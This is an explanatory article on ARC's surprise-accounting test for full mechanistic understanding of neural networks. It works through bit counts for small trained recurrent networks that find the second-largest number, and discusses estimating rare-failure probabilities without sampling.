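Matching sampling is ARC's practical test. For full understanding it uses a stricter one, surprise accounting, which adds up two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

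Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates with eight binary inputs always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible input combinations, so without an explanation the result is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits.

One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Finding an OR there instead of an AND adds 1 bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits of surprise remain, so the total is about 107 bits. A better explanation also uses the fact that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Checking this adds 22 bits, one for each matching pair of gates or connections. The output must then be TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

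ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits. If an explanation contains many more coincidences than the selection process could have produced, it probably omits a pattern that links them.

The total depends on what the researcher considers possible beforehand. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND was the only alternative and equally likely. For a trained network, the researcher must make many such assumptions.

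### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons. Their task is to output the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest one ARC describes reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After reading *x₀* and then *x₁*, its neurons hold

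$$h=\big(\max(0,\,x_1-x_0),\ \max(0,\,x_0-x_1)\big)$$

For 3 followed by 5, this gives (2, 0), and the network picks the first position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. The logit for the second position minus the logit for the first equals *a₀x₀* − *a₁x₁*, where both coefficients are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC counted the surprise of each check:

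| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons exceeds 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

The near-equality counts as 11 bits per region because a match to one part in 2¹¹ is about as unlikely as 11 heads in a row. The same figures give a predicted error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate, so the accuracy is no longer surprising once the checks are done. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

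ARC concludes that it probably understands this network fully, because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to make the coefficients so nearly equal. This is reasonable, but ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so even for this network the comparison that defines full understanding depends on a guess.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region would no longer be an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the first. Its analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

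The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Two track the maximum. After the numbers 3 and 9, one holds 3, the previous maximum, and the other holds 6, the amount by which the 9 raised it. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one recent number.

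Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest, in which case it drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons. The network computes all ten maxima, each with a different number left out, and is 99% accurate.

ARC still does not understand the trained network. It cannot match most of the 16 trained neurons to the 22 in its own design, and most of the 11 neurons it has not explained are densely connected. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, and it has not worked out how the approximation errors affect the output. Like the transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built, ARC's better-performing design shows one way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently. Five neurons with clear functions might count as good progress in a circuit study, but they are not enough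 to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

### Whether anyone has met the challenge

ARC has invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The challenge appears to still be open. ARC's main result since then is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method calculates how each layer changes the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics (cumulants) of the activations. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

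The method drops the highest-order statistics, which are small when the weights are random. ARC does not expect it to work for every trained network, because the dropped statistics could be the largest ones. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step. The 432-parameter network is both trained and recurrent, so both difficulties apply to it.

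Deeper networks cause difficulties too. In 2026 ARC ran a competition to estimate the outputs of random MLPs with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to a participant who blogs as jamesrahenry, methods using carefully chosen samples beat purely analytic ones in the first phase. In the participant's own tests, analytic methods and sampling performed almost equally well at this size, and the analytic methods could handle deeper networks when the layers were wider. The post dates from August 2026, before ARC released the results on its hidden test networks.

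### Calculation and human insight

One could object that these standards reward calculation more than insight. ARC describes its analysis of the ten-parameter network as "pretty 'brute force'", yet counts it as full understanding. ARC replies that human understanding is not its aim. It would accept an explanation as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it to make good estimates. ARC therefore describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

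This fits ARC's purpose of estimating the probability of rare and catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. A person doesn't need to be able to follow the explanation for it to serve this purpose.

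For anyone who wants to know how a transformer infers a rule, the reply amounts to a concession of the objection. An algorithm could estimate the accuracy well without giving a person any idea of what the network does. The standards discourage brute-force calculation to some extent, because it makes a proof long and adds bits to the surprise, but an explanation with a low surprise score can still be unreadable.

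Mechanistic estimates are more convincing as a check on explanations that people can already read. For example, the two-layer induction head estimates transition probabilities from its prompt. With three possible tokens and 100 positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ prompts, too many to test. A mechanistic estimate would have to predict the network's average loss from the explanation. If the explanation included only the counting formula, the estimated loss would differ from the measured loss wherever partial matches affect the predictions, and the researchers would know that something was missing.
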